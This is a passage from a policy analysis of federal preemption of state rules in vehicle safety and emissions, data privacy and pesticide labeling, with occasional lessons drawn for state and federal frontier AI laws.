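The 1966 Act preserved lawsuits, so juries could in principle have pushed carmakers to install airbags sooner than regulators required. But every federal appeals court that considered such a claim blocked it, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2000.

Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that Honda had been negligent to leave it out. The Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4, finding that the Department of Transportation had deliberately avoided an all-airbag rule in 1984. The department wanted carmakers to try different devices, partly to learn which worked best and partly to avoid another public backlash like the one against seat-belt interlocks. It also wanted the devices phased in gradually. A legal duty to put airbags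 in every 1987 Accord would have defeated both aims. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that earlier airbags would have served the rule's safety purpose.

In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), all eight justices who took part allowed a suit over seat belts to go ahead. Thanh Williamson had died in a head-on crash in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in an aisle seat with only a lap belt, while relatives with lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal rule let carmakers choose either kind of belt for that seat, much as the 1984 rule had let them choose between airbags and automatic belts. But the department had no safety reason for wanting a mix of belts. It had allowed lap belts mainly because shoulder belts in those seats would have been less cost-effective. The Court reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to block lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum.

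A savings clause therefore protects state lawsuits more when regulators allow a choice to save money than when the choice is part of their safety plan. Suppose a federal AI rule let developers test their models using either outside auditors or their own staff. If the agency allowed both to find out which worked better, a developer could cite *Geier* to block a suit over its failure to use auditors. If the agency only wanted to spare smaller developers the expense, *Williamson* would favor the injured person.

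The *Williamson* ruling came too late to change the seat belt rule. In 2002, Congress had ordered shoulder belts for rear middle seats, and all new cars had to have them by September 2007.

### California's limits and the federal ones

California applied its first exhaust limits to 1966 models, and the federal government applied the same limits to 1968 models. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reviews this history and describes the first federal standards as "largely borrowed from California." California also required on-board diagnostics, which warn drivers when a car's emission controls fail, two years before Congress did.

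The table compares later limits on three smog-forming pollutants: hydrocarbons, the closely related organic gases, and nitrogen oxides. The years are model years.

| Limit on new cars, in grams per mile | California | National |
|---|---|---|
| First limit on nitrogen oxides | 1971 (4.0) | 1973 (3.0) |
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1977 | 1980 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1.0 | 1980 | 1981 |
| Hydrocarbons other than methane, 0.25 | 1993 | 1994 |
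| Organic gases, average of about 0.075 across new cars | 2000 | 2001 |
| Organic gases and nitrogen oxides combined, average of 0.030 | 2025 | 2025 |

California was usually first, but by only one to three years, and its limits and the federal ones eventually converged. Comparing model years understates California's influence in one respect, because California adopted the 0.030 limit in 2012 and the EPA adopted it in 2014.

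Federal car standards were sometimes stricter than California's. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90 percent in car emissions, including a hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile by 1975, which was stricter than anything California then required. California reached that limit first because the federal government kept postponing it. From 1981 until 1993, the national limit on carbon monoxide was 3.4 grams per mile, compared with 7.0 in California. California wanted to allow more carbon monoxide in exchange for less nitrogen oxide, and it could do so because since 1977 the EPA has had to judge the state's standards as a package.

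California led more clearly on greenhouse gases. In 2002 it passed the first law to limit them, and it wrote rules for 2009 models. The EPA refused a waiver in 2008 and granted it in 2009. Federal limits followed for 2012 models, after carmakers that had fought California's rules in court agreed to support a national version.

### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for how a large market with strict rules can lead other places to tighten theirs. Companies may build everything to the strict standard because making two versions costs too much. Alternatively, companies that already have to meet the standard in one large market may stop resisting it elsewhere, which makes it easier for other governments to adopt.

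For decades, carmakers mostly sold "California cars" in one state and "49-state cars" in the rest, so a strict California rule by itself did little for someone buying a car in Ohio. The national gains came when other governments copied California.

The best example of state power raising standards nationwide is the cleaner cars that went on sale across the country in 2001. Congress had barred the EPA from requiring stricter tailpipe limits until model year 2004, three years later. But New York and Massachusetts had begun adopting California's standards in the early 1990s, and other northeastern states were considering them. In 1998 carmakers agreed to sell cars nearly as clean as California's throughout the country, and in return several of those states promised not to adopt California's rules for the time being.

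The market covered by California's standards also grew as other states adopted them. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations.

But a strict state rule can also move pollution to other states. Federal fuel economy standards apply to the average of all the cars a company sells in the country, so a company that sells more efficient cars in California can sell less efficient ones elsewhere and still comply. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Lawrence Goulder, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem, 2012) modeled the greenhouse gas limits that California and 13 other states planned to enforce. It found that higher emissions elsewhere would cancel most of the savings from new cars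 in those states. The problem largely disappears if the federal government adopts the same limits, as it did from 2012.

Some of California's experiments failed. In 1990 it required electric cars to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. The batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets. The mandate had not become national, so most of the country avoided its cost.

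Frontier AI developers have more reason than carmakers to follow one strict state's rules nationwide, because training a separate model for a state such as Illinois would be expensive. State AI laws could therefore protect people in other states even if Congress never enacted similar ones.

### Congress revokes three of California's waivers

In 2025 Congress took back part of California's power using the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a new federal regulation by a simple majority in each chamber, with no Senate filibuster. That February, the EPA took three waivers that the Biden administration had granted, labeled them as regulations, and sent them to Congress. The most important waiver covered California's plan to raise the zero-emission share of new cars to 100 percent by 2035, and the other two covered trucks.

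The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that waivers were not regulations and that the Act did not apply. The Senate parliamentarian agreed. The Senate passed the resolutions in May despite this advice, a step the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program calls "an unusual occurrence." President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that Congress misused the Act and violated the separation of powers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The government replied, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce also argues that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress broke the Act, in a brief described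 on its page for *California v. United States*.

The states may well lose. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling, according to Law360's *State of California et al v United States of America et al*. In July an appeals court let groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case on the government's side. By late October the trial court had not ruled on whether the revocation was lawful.

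California has meanwhile let carmakers meet its older standards. The EPA then tried to remove some of those too, sending Congress four more waivers in June 2026, including the 2009 waiver for greenhouse gases, and two in July covering harbor boats and ships in port. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that California would have indefinitely lost its power to regulate tailpipe emissions if Congress had canceled the waivers. The Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so a later president could not easily have restored them.

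On September 2, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to withdraw or correct these submissions. She noted that, according to their own text, the waivers are not rules. California Attorney General Rob Bonta welcomed the decision in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction* (2026), saying federal standards should set a minimum for states, "not a ceiling." The order is preliminary and does not restore the three waivers that Congress canceled in 2025.

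The waiver had survived for more than 50 years under presidents of both parties, and removing it by ordinary legislation would probably have required 60 votes in the Senate. If a federal AI law let states set stronger rules only with an agency's permission, that power could be similarly vulnerable. If the law instead left stronger state laws in place, an agency would have no waiver to send to Congress.

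### Federal vehicle rules in late 2026

Federal emission rules have been moving in the other direction. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The agency now argues that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate pollutants that have no direct local or regional effects. States, cities and health groups have challenged the decision. According to Harvard's program, if a court accepted the EPA's argument, future administrations could not use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases at all. The case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

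For now, California's older limits, which other states have copied, are the country's only greenhouse gas limits on new cars. The Justice Department sued in March 2026 to end those as well, arguing that a separate federal law on fuel economy preempts them.

Smog rules have changed less. In May, the EPA proposed delaying its next set of limits from model year 2027 to 2029, and in July it proposed loosening some requirements for heavy trucks.

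In September 2026 the Transportation Department cut the average fuel economy that new cars and light trucks must reach by 2031 from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon, according to Claims Journal's *US Finalizes New Lower Fuel Economy Standards in Boost For Gas-Powered Vehicles* (2026). The department estimates that new vehicles will cost less, but that fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions will be higher for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) defends the change as bringing the program "into compliance with the law" and removing distortions in how companies design cars. Congress had already cut the fine for missing the standard to zero in 2025.

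Carmakers have changed sides as federal policy has changed. In 2024 their main trade group and Ford asked to help defend the EPA's new emission limits in court. *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026) reports that by June 2026 carmakers were asking a court not to bring back federal climate standards, warning that they might have to restrict sales of gasoline cars to comply. The trade group also praised the weaker fuel economy rule, saying the Biden version had "effectively required a switchover to electric vehicles" that buyers did not want.

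### Scoring the two designs

| Measure | Crash safety | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest state rule before preemption | Front seat belts in new cars, in Wisconsin and other states | California's limits for 1966 models |
| Rule that bound most of the country afterwards | Federal standards from January 1968, including front shoulder belts | Federal limits for 1968 models, the same as California's |
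| Years until the next tightening | 1 (head restraints, January 1969) | 2 (stricter limits for 1970 models) |

The count for safety starts in 1968 because the 1966 Act did not block state standards until federal ones were in force. Under both designs, preemption raised the standard in most of the country, and federal regulators soon tightened it again. For cigarettes, by contrast, Congress set a weaker rule in place of a strict one that was about to take effect.

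The designs differed more in later decades. Smog limits became stricter in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Safety standards also kept growing, and federal rules required electronic stability control by model year 2012 and rear cameras from 2018. Preemption therefore did not freeze safety standards in general, but it kept states from requiring a device first when federal regulators delayed, as they did with airbags.

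### Whether technology or public pressure explains the gains

Better technology made strict limits on car exhaust possible, but it did not make governments adopt them. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust before it leaves the car, appeared on most new American cars in 1975. Western Europe did not effectively require them until the early 1990s, even though European companies were already fitting them to cars exported to the United States. This delay is a reason to doubt that technology alone would have produced cleaner cars regardless of what Congress did about state power.

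Public pressure is a better rival explanation. The 1970 Clean Air Act passed at the height of the environmental movement, and its targets went well beyond California's. Japan had no equivalent of California's waiver, but it adopted nitrogen oxide limits for 1978 that were stricter than either America's or California's. Its example shows that a national government can adopt strict rules without a state going first.

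Fuel economy offers a test within the American car industry. In 1975 Congress set national fuel economy standards and barred states from adopting their own, with no exception for California. The standard for passenger cars reached 27.5 miles per gallon for 1985 models and was still 27.5 for 2010 models. Over the same 25 years, the federal government tightened its limits on smog-forming pollution from cars several times. The same companies had to meet both sets of standards, and engineers had ways to improve both fuel economy and emissions.

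This comparison fits the claim that California's power mattered, but does not prove it. Gasoline was cheap for much of that period, so drivers had little reason to demand better mileage, while people could see and breathe smog. Congress also blocked regulators from raising the fuel economy standard for several years in the 1990s. The agreement behind the cleaner cars of 2001 is harder to explain by public opinion alone, since carmakers made it with states that were threatening to use California's rules.

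State power to set vehicle standards probably brought some national emission limits forward by a few years and kept pressure on regulators when federal interest faded, but it did not produce most of the improvement by itself. Crash safety improved a great deal without that power. Deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in recent years, though safer roads, better medical care and state laws on seat belts and drunk driving account for part of that decline.

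## Data privacy and whether differing state laws are workable

Congress has regulated privacy one kind of data at a time. It lets states set stricter rules than its own for health and bank records, but not for commercial email or parts of credit reporting. It has passed no general law on data breaches or consumer data, so states wrote their own. Privacy therefore offers a comparison of several approaches to preemption within one field, and a long test of the complaint that companies cannot cope with dozens of different state laws.

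### Federal floors for health and bank records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to federal rules on when doctors, hospitals and insurers may disclose medical records. Most of them had to comply from April 2003. The rules displace contrary state laws, except those that protect privacy more strictly. Texas used this exception in 2011 to extend similar duties to almost anyone who handles medical records. Congress strengthened the federal rules in 2009 by requiring health companies to tell patients about data breaches, as most states already required of businesses in general.

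The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets a bank share a customer's information with outside companies unless the customer objects (an opt-out rule). States may instead require the bank to get consent first (an opt-in rule). North Dakota's legislature dropped its opt-in rule in 2001 to match the federal law, and voters restored it in a 2002 referendum. California adopted an opt-in rule in 2003. Most states did not follow, and Congress has never tightened the basic opt-out rule.

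In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, Fitzgerald (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the privacy group EPIC that eight federal privacy laws let states set stricter rules and that no wave of state laws followed. This should reassure companies that expect chaos if Congress sets only minimum standards. It also weakens the claim that states will keep raising standards whenever Congress lets them.

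### Credit reports and the expiry date of 2004

Fitzgerald's list includes the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, but parts of that law have been a ceiling since 1996. That year Congress strengthened the act and barred states from regulating certain subjects, including how affiliates (companies under common ownership) share customer data. The bar was due to expire at the start of 2004, but Congress made it permanent in December 2003, as it had done earlier with the bar on state rules for cigarette advertising. The 2003 law also gave people a free credit report every year, which several states already required, and let them stop affiliates from using their data for marketing.

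California's 2003 financial privacy law was subject to two federal laws that treat state rules differently. It required financial companies to get customers' consent before sharing their data with outside companies, and that rule survived because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets states set stricter protections. California's law also let customers opt out of data sharing among affiliates, but a federal appeals court held in 2005 that the Fair Credit Reporting Act partly blocked that rule.

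States kept experimenting in areas Congress had left open. Starting in 2003, California let people freeze their credit files so that thieves could not open accounts in their names, and nearly every state followed. In 2018 Congress made freezes free nationwide and preempted state rules on them.

### The 2003 spam law

In September 2003 California banned most commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act that December, and it took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's ban was due to start. The Act lets a company email anyone until that person opts out, and ordinary recipients cannot sue under it. It also preempts state laws on commercial email, except those against falsehood and deception.

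The federal rule was much weaker than California's, but it gave people in many other states a new right to opt out. In 2008 the FTC barred companies from charging a fee or demanding personal details from people who wanted to opt out. The opt-out principle has not changed in almost 23 years. The European Union and Canada generally require consent, so an opt-in rule was feasible.

California's ban might not have reduced spam much, because the worst senders hid their identities and ignored the law. It would have had more effect on marketing email from established companies, which are easy to find and have something to lose in a lawsuit.

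### Breach notices in all fifty states

California passed the first data-breach law in 2002. From July 2003, companies had to tell Californians if an intruder had acquired sensitive data about them, such as Social Security numbers. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. No other state required notice, and ChoicePoint told more than 100,000 people elsewhere only after a public outcry.

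Other states then acted quickly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) counts eight more laws that took effect in 2005 and 19 in 2006. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach law. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to pass theirs, in 2018. Congress held at least four hearings on the subject in 2005 but never passed a general breach law.

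A federal breach-notification law in 2005 could have protected people in Alabama 13 years before the state's own law did. But it might have required fewer notices than California's did. The FTC's chairman told the Senate that year that companies should notify people when a breach created "a significant risk of identity theft." At least 25 states eventually required notice whenever an unauthorized person had probably acquired the data, whether or not harm seemed likely.

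### Whether the notices reduced identity theft

Because states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, Romanosky and colleagues could estimate the laws' effect on identity theft. They counted identity theft complaints to the FTC in each state for every half-year from 2002 to 2009. They then compared the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change in states that had not, adjusting for income, unemployment, population, other fraud complaints and credit-freeze laws. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent.

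That figure is uncertain. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier draft, which used data only to 2007, found a reduction of about 2 percent. That effect was not statistically significant, but the researcher Adam Shostack pointed out in *Please read more carefully* that this did not prove the laws useless. A later manuscript put the average reduction at 5.7 percent, but found an effect close to zero outside the more urban states.

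Romanosky and colleagues say that identity theft caused by breaches fell, but their data covered complaints about all identity theft. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6 percent fall in the total would mean that breach-related theft fell by at least a sixth, which seems like a large effect for a letter that many people ignore. People may also have reported more thefts after learning about them from a notice, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

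The laws could also work by making companies afraid of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers leave after a breach, using the 2014 theft of 56 million card numbers from Home Depot. They compared 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go. Sales did not fall measurably at the stores with a Lowe's nearby. The sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent loss, but customer visits, which were measured more precisely, did not fall either. Companies still have other reasons to avoid breaches, including lawsuits and the cost of sending notices.

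*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) found that the laws' effects depended on their details. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10 percent, while basic notices to consumers had small effects. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased those reports by 4 percent. On that evidence, the narrower federal rule proposed in 2005 might have worked better than the stricter state laws.

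Nobody could have made these comparisons if Congress had imposed one rule at the start. Kesari's result also mildly supports requiring developers to report incidents to officials, as the three frontier AI laws do, though serious AI incidents are too rare to study in the same way.

### State consumer privacy laws

In 2018 California passed the first general consumer privacy law, which lets people see and delete the data a company holds about them and stop the company from selling it. Voters strengthened it in 2020. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 states with comprehensive laws, including four passed in 2026. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, counted 23 in June because it leaves out Florida's narrower law, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that the four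 newest laws take effect in 2027 and 2028.

Nearly all of these laws follow the same template. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, traces it to a bill that failed in Washington State and then became the model for Virginia's 2021 law. Technology companies promoted the template, which sets loose limits on data collection. In most of these states, a company may collect whatever is relevant to the purposes listed in its own privacy policy. Connecticut's attorney general called his state's version an "exploitable standard."

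Some states have since gone further. Maryland limits data collection to what a company needs to provide the product a customer asked for. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports that Virginia has banned the sale of precise location data. No state passed a new comprehensive law in 2025, but nine revised theirs, often broadening them, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) finds that Republican-led states are now passing lighter versions of the template while Democratic-led states are adding duties. State laws have raised privacy protection a good deal in Maryland and much less in Alabama.

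### How companies comply and what it costs

A customer's home state determines which breach notice law applies, so an Oregon retailer that loses data about Californians must notify them under California law. Companies therefore sort the affected people by state and check each state's deadline and required wording. They cannot always follow the strictest law everywhere, because some state laws conflict. California requires the notice to describe what happened, while Massachusetts forbids it to describe the nature of the breach, so national companies use a second template for Massachusetts residents.

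For consumer privacy, a company can build one program around the shared template and add features for states that differ, especially California. It can also offer the strictest state's rights to everyone. Microsoft said in 2019 that it would extend the main California rights to all its US customers. Twelve states require websites to honor a browser setting that opts a person out of data sales, and a site that builds this feature for one state can use it in the others.

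Complying with differing state laws is easier for large companies. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the House subcommittee that small and mid-sized businesses could not "realistically navigate" a 50-state legal strategy, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). Many of the smallest do not have to comply, because the template typically covers only companies that handle data on tens of thousands of a state's residents, and Texas and Nebraska exempt most small businesses. But states are lowering their thresholds, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), so more small businesses may have to comply.

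The cost of differences between state privacy laws is unknown, as it is for AI laws. A 2019 study for California's justice department put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy law at up to $55 billion, but that figure covers only one law. In 2022, when only three states had passed such laws, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, projected that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.

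A single federal law would lower compliance costs for some companies and raise them for others. *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss of the federal bill now before the House, predicts simpler compliance programs for companies that operate nationwide. But companies that operate only in states without a privacy law would have to comply with one for the first time.

Companies have followed differing state data breach laws for two decades, so such differences are workable, at least for companies large enough to have lawyers. The three frontier AI laws should be easier to follow because there are fewer of them and their heaviest duties fall only on large companies.

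### Why the federal privacy bills failed

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to passing. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed to provide a product, allowed some private lawsuits and displaced most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it 53–2 that July. Kerry recounts that Speaker Nancy Pelosi then declined to bring it to a vote because California's leaders objected to the preemption. The bill might have failed anyway, since Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, had not agreed to it.

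The 2024 version, the American Privacy Rights Act, had several problems besides preemption. *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* (Snow, 2024) reports that the ACLU and 55 other groups opposed overriding state law. Senator Ted Cruz objected to private lawsuits. The bill's House sponsor removed a civil rights section to win over Republicans, but lost the support of Democrats and advocacy groups instead. Republican leaders also opposed the bill, and the full committee never voted on it.

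In February 2025 House Republicans formed a working group without Democrats, and in April 2026 it produced the SECURE Data Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the June AI draft, is a sponsor. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, but it would also let companies define their purposes for collecting it. It would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court read similar words broadly in *Morales*, the airline fare case. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the clause might also displace some state lawsuits over data breaches.

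Fitzgerald calls the bill weaker than the weakest state law, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* places it closest to the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Utah's. Either way, it would set a lower standard than California's or Maryland's. ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* replies that provisions that sound stronger do not necessarily produce better results. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches is an example.

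Republicans and Democrats split over the bill at a June hearing. In September, IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law by year's end was "vanishingly small."

The delay has probably made preemption harder. Only five states had general privacy laws when the House committee approved the 2022 bill. Kerry expects more members of Congress to resist now because more of them have a state law to defend. The same could happen with AI if more states pass frontier laws before Congress acts.

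### People in states with no privacy law

Supporters of a federal law can fairly reply that preserving state power has left many people with very little privacy protection. The 23 states that IAPP lists as having comprehensive privacy laws contain about 48 percent of the US population by 2024 census estimates, so more than half of Americans live in states without one, eight years after California passed the first. Laws on particular kinds of data still protect them, and some companies extend California's rights to everyone, but those companies can withdraw the rights at any time.

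This reply was strongest in 2022. EPIC supported that year's bill and the first version of the 2024 bill, despite disliking their preemption clauses, because it thought their rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. If the 2022 bill had become law, people in the 45 states without a general privacy law would have gained more protection than most of them have now. Defending California's authority may have deprived them of that protection. Although the bill failed, Maryland later based its limit on data collection on the bill's wording.

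The 2026 bill offers a worse trade. People in Ohio would gain rights to see and delete their data, while Californians would lose, among other things, a tool that lets them order every registered data broker to delete their records in one step. More than 280,000 people had used it by April, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, but its consumer protection office also opposes the bill because it would leave the state unable to respond to new technologies, Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports.

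A federal law that set only minimum standards would help Ohio without hurting California. But as Zweifel-Keegan told StateScoop, industry has little reason to support a federal law that leaves the strictest state laws in place. No such bill has come close to passing. Kerry thinks only a bargain that trades preemption for strong federal rules can succeed. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept preemption if the federal law was at least as protective as his state's.

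### Scoring the privacy designs

| Design | Strictest state rule before the federal one | Rule that bound most of the country afterwards | Years until the next tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (floor) | State medical privacy laws, such as California's of 1981 | Federal privacy rules from 2003 | 6 (breach notices, 2009) |
| Bank records (floor) | Opt-in, as in North Dakota | Opt-out from 2001 | None in 25 years |
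| Credit data shared by affiliates (ceiling) | Vermont's consent rule, which Congress left in force | Federal limits from the 1996 amendments | 7 (marketing opt-out, 2003) |
| Commercial email (ceiling) | California's opt-in law, not yet in force | Opt-out from 2004 | 4 (minor change, 2008); opt-out principle unchanged |
| Breach notices (no general federal law) | No preemption | State laws, in 28 states by the end of 2006 and all 50 by 2018 | Not applicable |
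| Consumer privacy (no general federal law) | No preemption | No comprehensive law for just over half of Americans | Not applicable |

The federal spam law lowered the standard in California, raised it in many other states and then mostly froze it. But the federal rule on sharing bank records also stayed the same, even though states could set stricter ones, possibly because few people think about how their bank shares data, whereas they notice a letter about a stolen Social Security number. State power seems to have mattered most where voters could see a problem and legislators had a simple rule to copy.

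## Pesticide labels and whether lawsuits make up for weak federal rules

Since 1972, Congress has barred states from writing their own pesticide warnings, much as it did with cigarettes. But for much of that time, people who blamed a pesticide for their illness could still sue its manufacturer for failing to warn them. Roundup, a weedkiller that drew about 200,000 claims, is a good test of whether lawsuits can make up for a weak federal label. In June 2026, the Supreme Court blocked the main argument behind those claims.

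### Which powers states kept

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 (FIFRA) began as a licensing and labeling law, and Congress greatly strengthened it in 1972. A company must now register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, by submitting safety data and a proposed label. The EPA checks that normal use will not cause unreasonable harm and that the label has adequate warnings. A pesticide is "misbranded" if its label is misleading or its warnings are inadequate, and selling it is then illegal even if the EPA has registered it.

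The U.S. Code's *Authority of States* (2010), part of FIFRA, lets a state restrict the sale or use of a registered pesticide more strictly than federal law does, but bars it from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A state could therefore ban Roundup but could not require a cancer warning on its label.

States have sometimes used their power over pesticide sales and use to act before the EPA did. Rutrick (1993), in *Local Pesticide Regulation Since Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier*, describes how Massachusetts and Wisconsin restricted daminozide, a chemical used on apples, after the EPA had found that it caused cancer but before the agency restricted it. The EPA was also far behind in reviewing pesticides already on the market. Congress had ordered that review in 1972, and by 1986 the agency had re-registered none of the 50,000 products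 involved.

### Why most towns cannot regulate pesticides

In 1985 Casey, a Wisconsin town of 400 to 500 people, began requiring permits to spray pesticides on public land or from the air. Ralph Mortier applied to spray part of his land. The town refused to let him spray from the air and limited where he could spray from the ground. He sued, arguing that FIFRA gave the power to regulate pesticides to states and not to towns.

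In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the town. The Court reasoned that towns are parts of states, so each state could decide how much of its power to share with them. It also found that Congress had not taken over the whole field of pesticide regulation, because Congress would not then have needed a separate clause to stop states from changing labels.

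Pesticide makers and users then asked Congress and state legislatures to overrule towns like Casey. Rutrick reports that 160 farm, chemical and business groups joined the effort in Congress. They argued that the country's 83,000 local governments lacked the expertise to judge pesticides and that complying with many different rules would cost too much. Opponents replied that residents know the local water and climate, and that a town does not need scientists in order to require warning signs after spraying.

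The industry did much better in the states than in Congress. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Will State, Local Pesticide Bans Make More News* counts 43 states that restrict local pesticide rules in some way. According to the Pesticide Action Network, an advocacy group that opposes these laws, many of these states copied the exact wording of a bill drafted by industry lobbyists. Centner and Heric (2019) argue in *Anti-community state pesticide preemption laws prevent local governments from protecting people* that the laws harm people and property. Their argument rests on a discussion of trade-offs, so the evidence of harm is weaker than for laws blocking local smoking bans.

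### The "parallel requirements" test

Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers sprayed their fields in 2000 with Strongarm, a new weedkiller that Dow recommended on its label for "all areas where peanuts are grown." The farmers, whose soil was alkaline, said Strongarm stunted their peanuts and failed to control the weeds. A federal appeals court held that FIFRA blocked their claims because a verdict against Dow would push the company to change its label.

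The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). It said a court must first ask whether the state-law duty is a requirement about labeling. Duties to design a reasonably safe product, test it carefully and honor a warranty are not labeling requirements, even if losing a lawsuit over them would give a company a reason to rewrite its label. A duty to warn is a labeling requirement, so the court must then ask whether it demands anything that federal law does not. If the state and federal requirements are equivalent, or "parallel," the lawsuit can go ahead.

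Suppose a state lets farmers sue over false statements on pesticide labels. FIFRA forbids such statements too. The EPA had stopped checking whether weedkillers worked as promised, so it had never decided whether Dow's Strongarm suited alkaline soil. A farmer who proved Dow's recommendation false would be enforcing a rule found in both state and federal law, so the claim would pass the test.

Suppose a farmworker argues that a label marked "CAUTION" should have been marked "DANGER." An EPA regulation assigns those words according to how toxic a product is. A jury that required the stronger word would contradict the regulation, so the claim would fail.

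The Court left it to the lower court to decide whether Texas law on fraud and warnings matched FIFRA. The smokers in *Cipollone* could not have used this test, because the 1969 cigarette law barred state requirements even when they matched federal ones.

### The Roundup litigation

Monsanto introduced Roundup in 1974, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Since 1991 the EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's original active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer in people, and it has never required a cancer warning. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans."

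IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the EPA has to decide whether ordinary use carries an unreasonable risk. The EPA also considered manufacturers' unpublished studies, whereas IARC relied on public ones. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA, according to the law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026). But a federal appeals court threw out part of the EPA's most recent formal decision on glyphosate, and the agency then withdrew the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (2025).

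Most plaintiffs had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. Only a couple of dozen cases reached a jury, and plaintiffs won about half. A California jury awarded Edwin Hardeman about $5 million for his losses and $75 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $20 million. A Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion. The threat of such verdicts led Monsanto to settle more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, or roughly $110,000 each, according to the law professor Michael Herz in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

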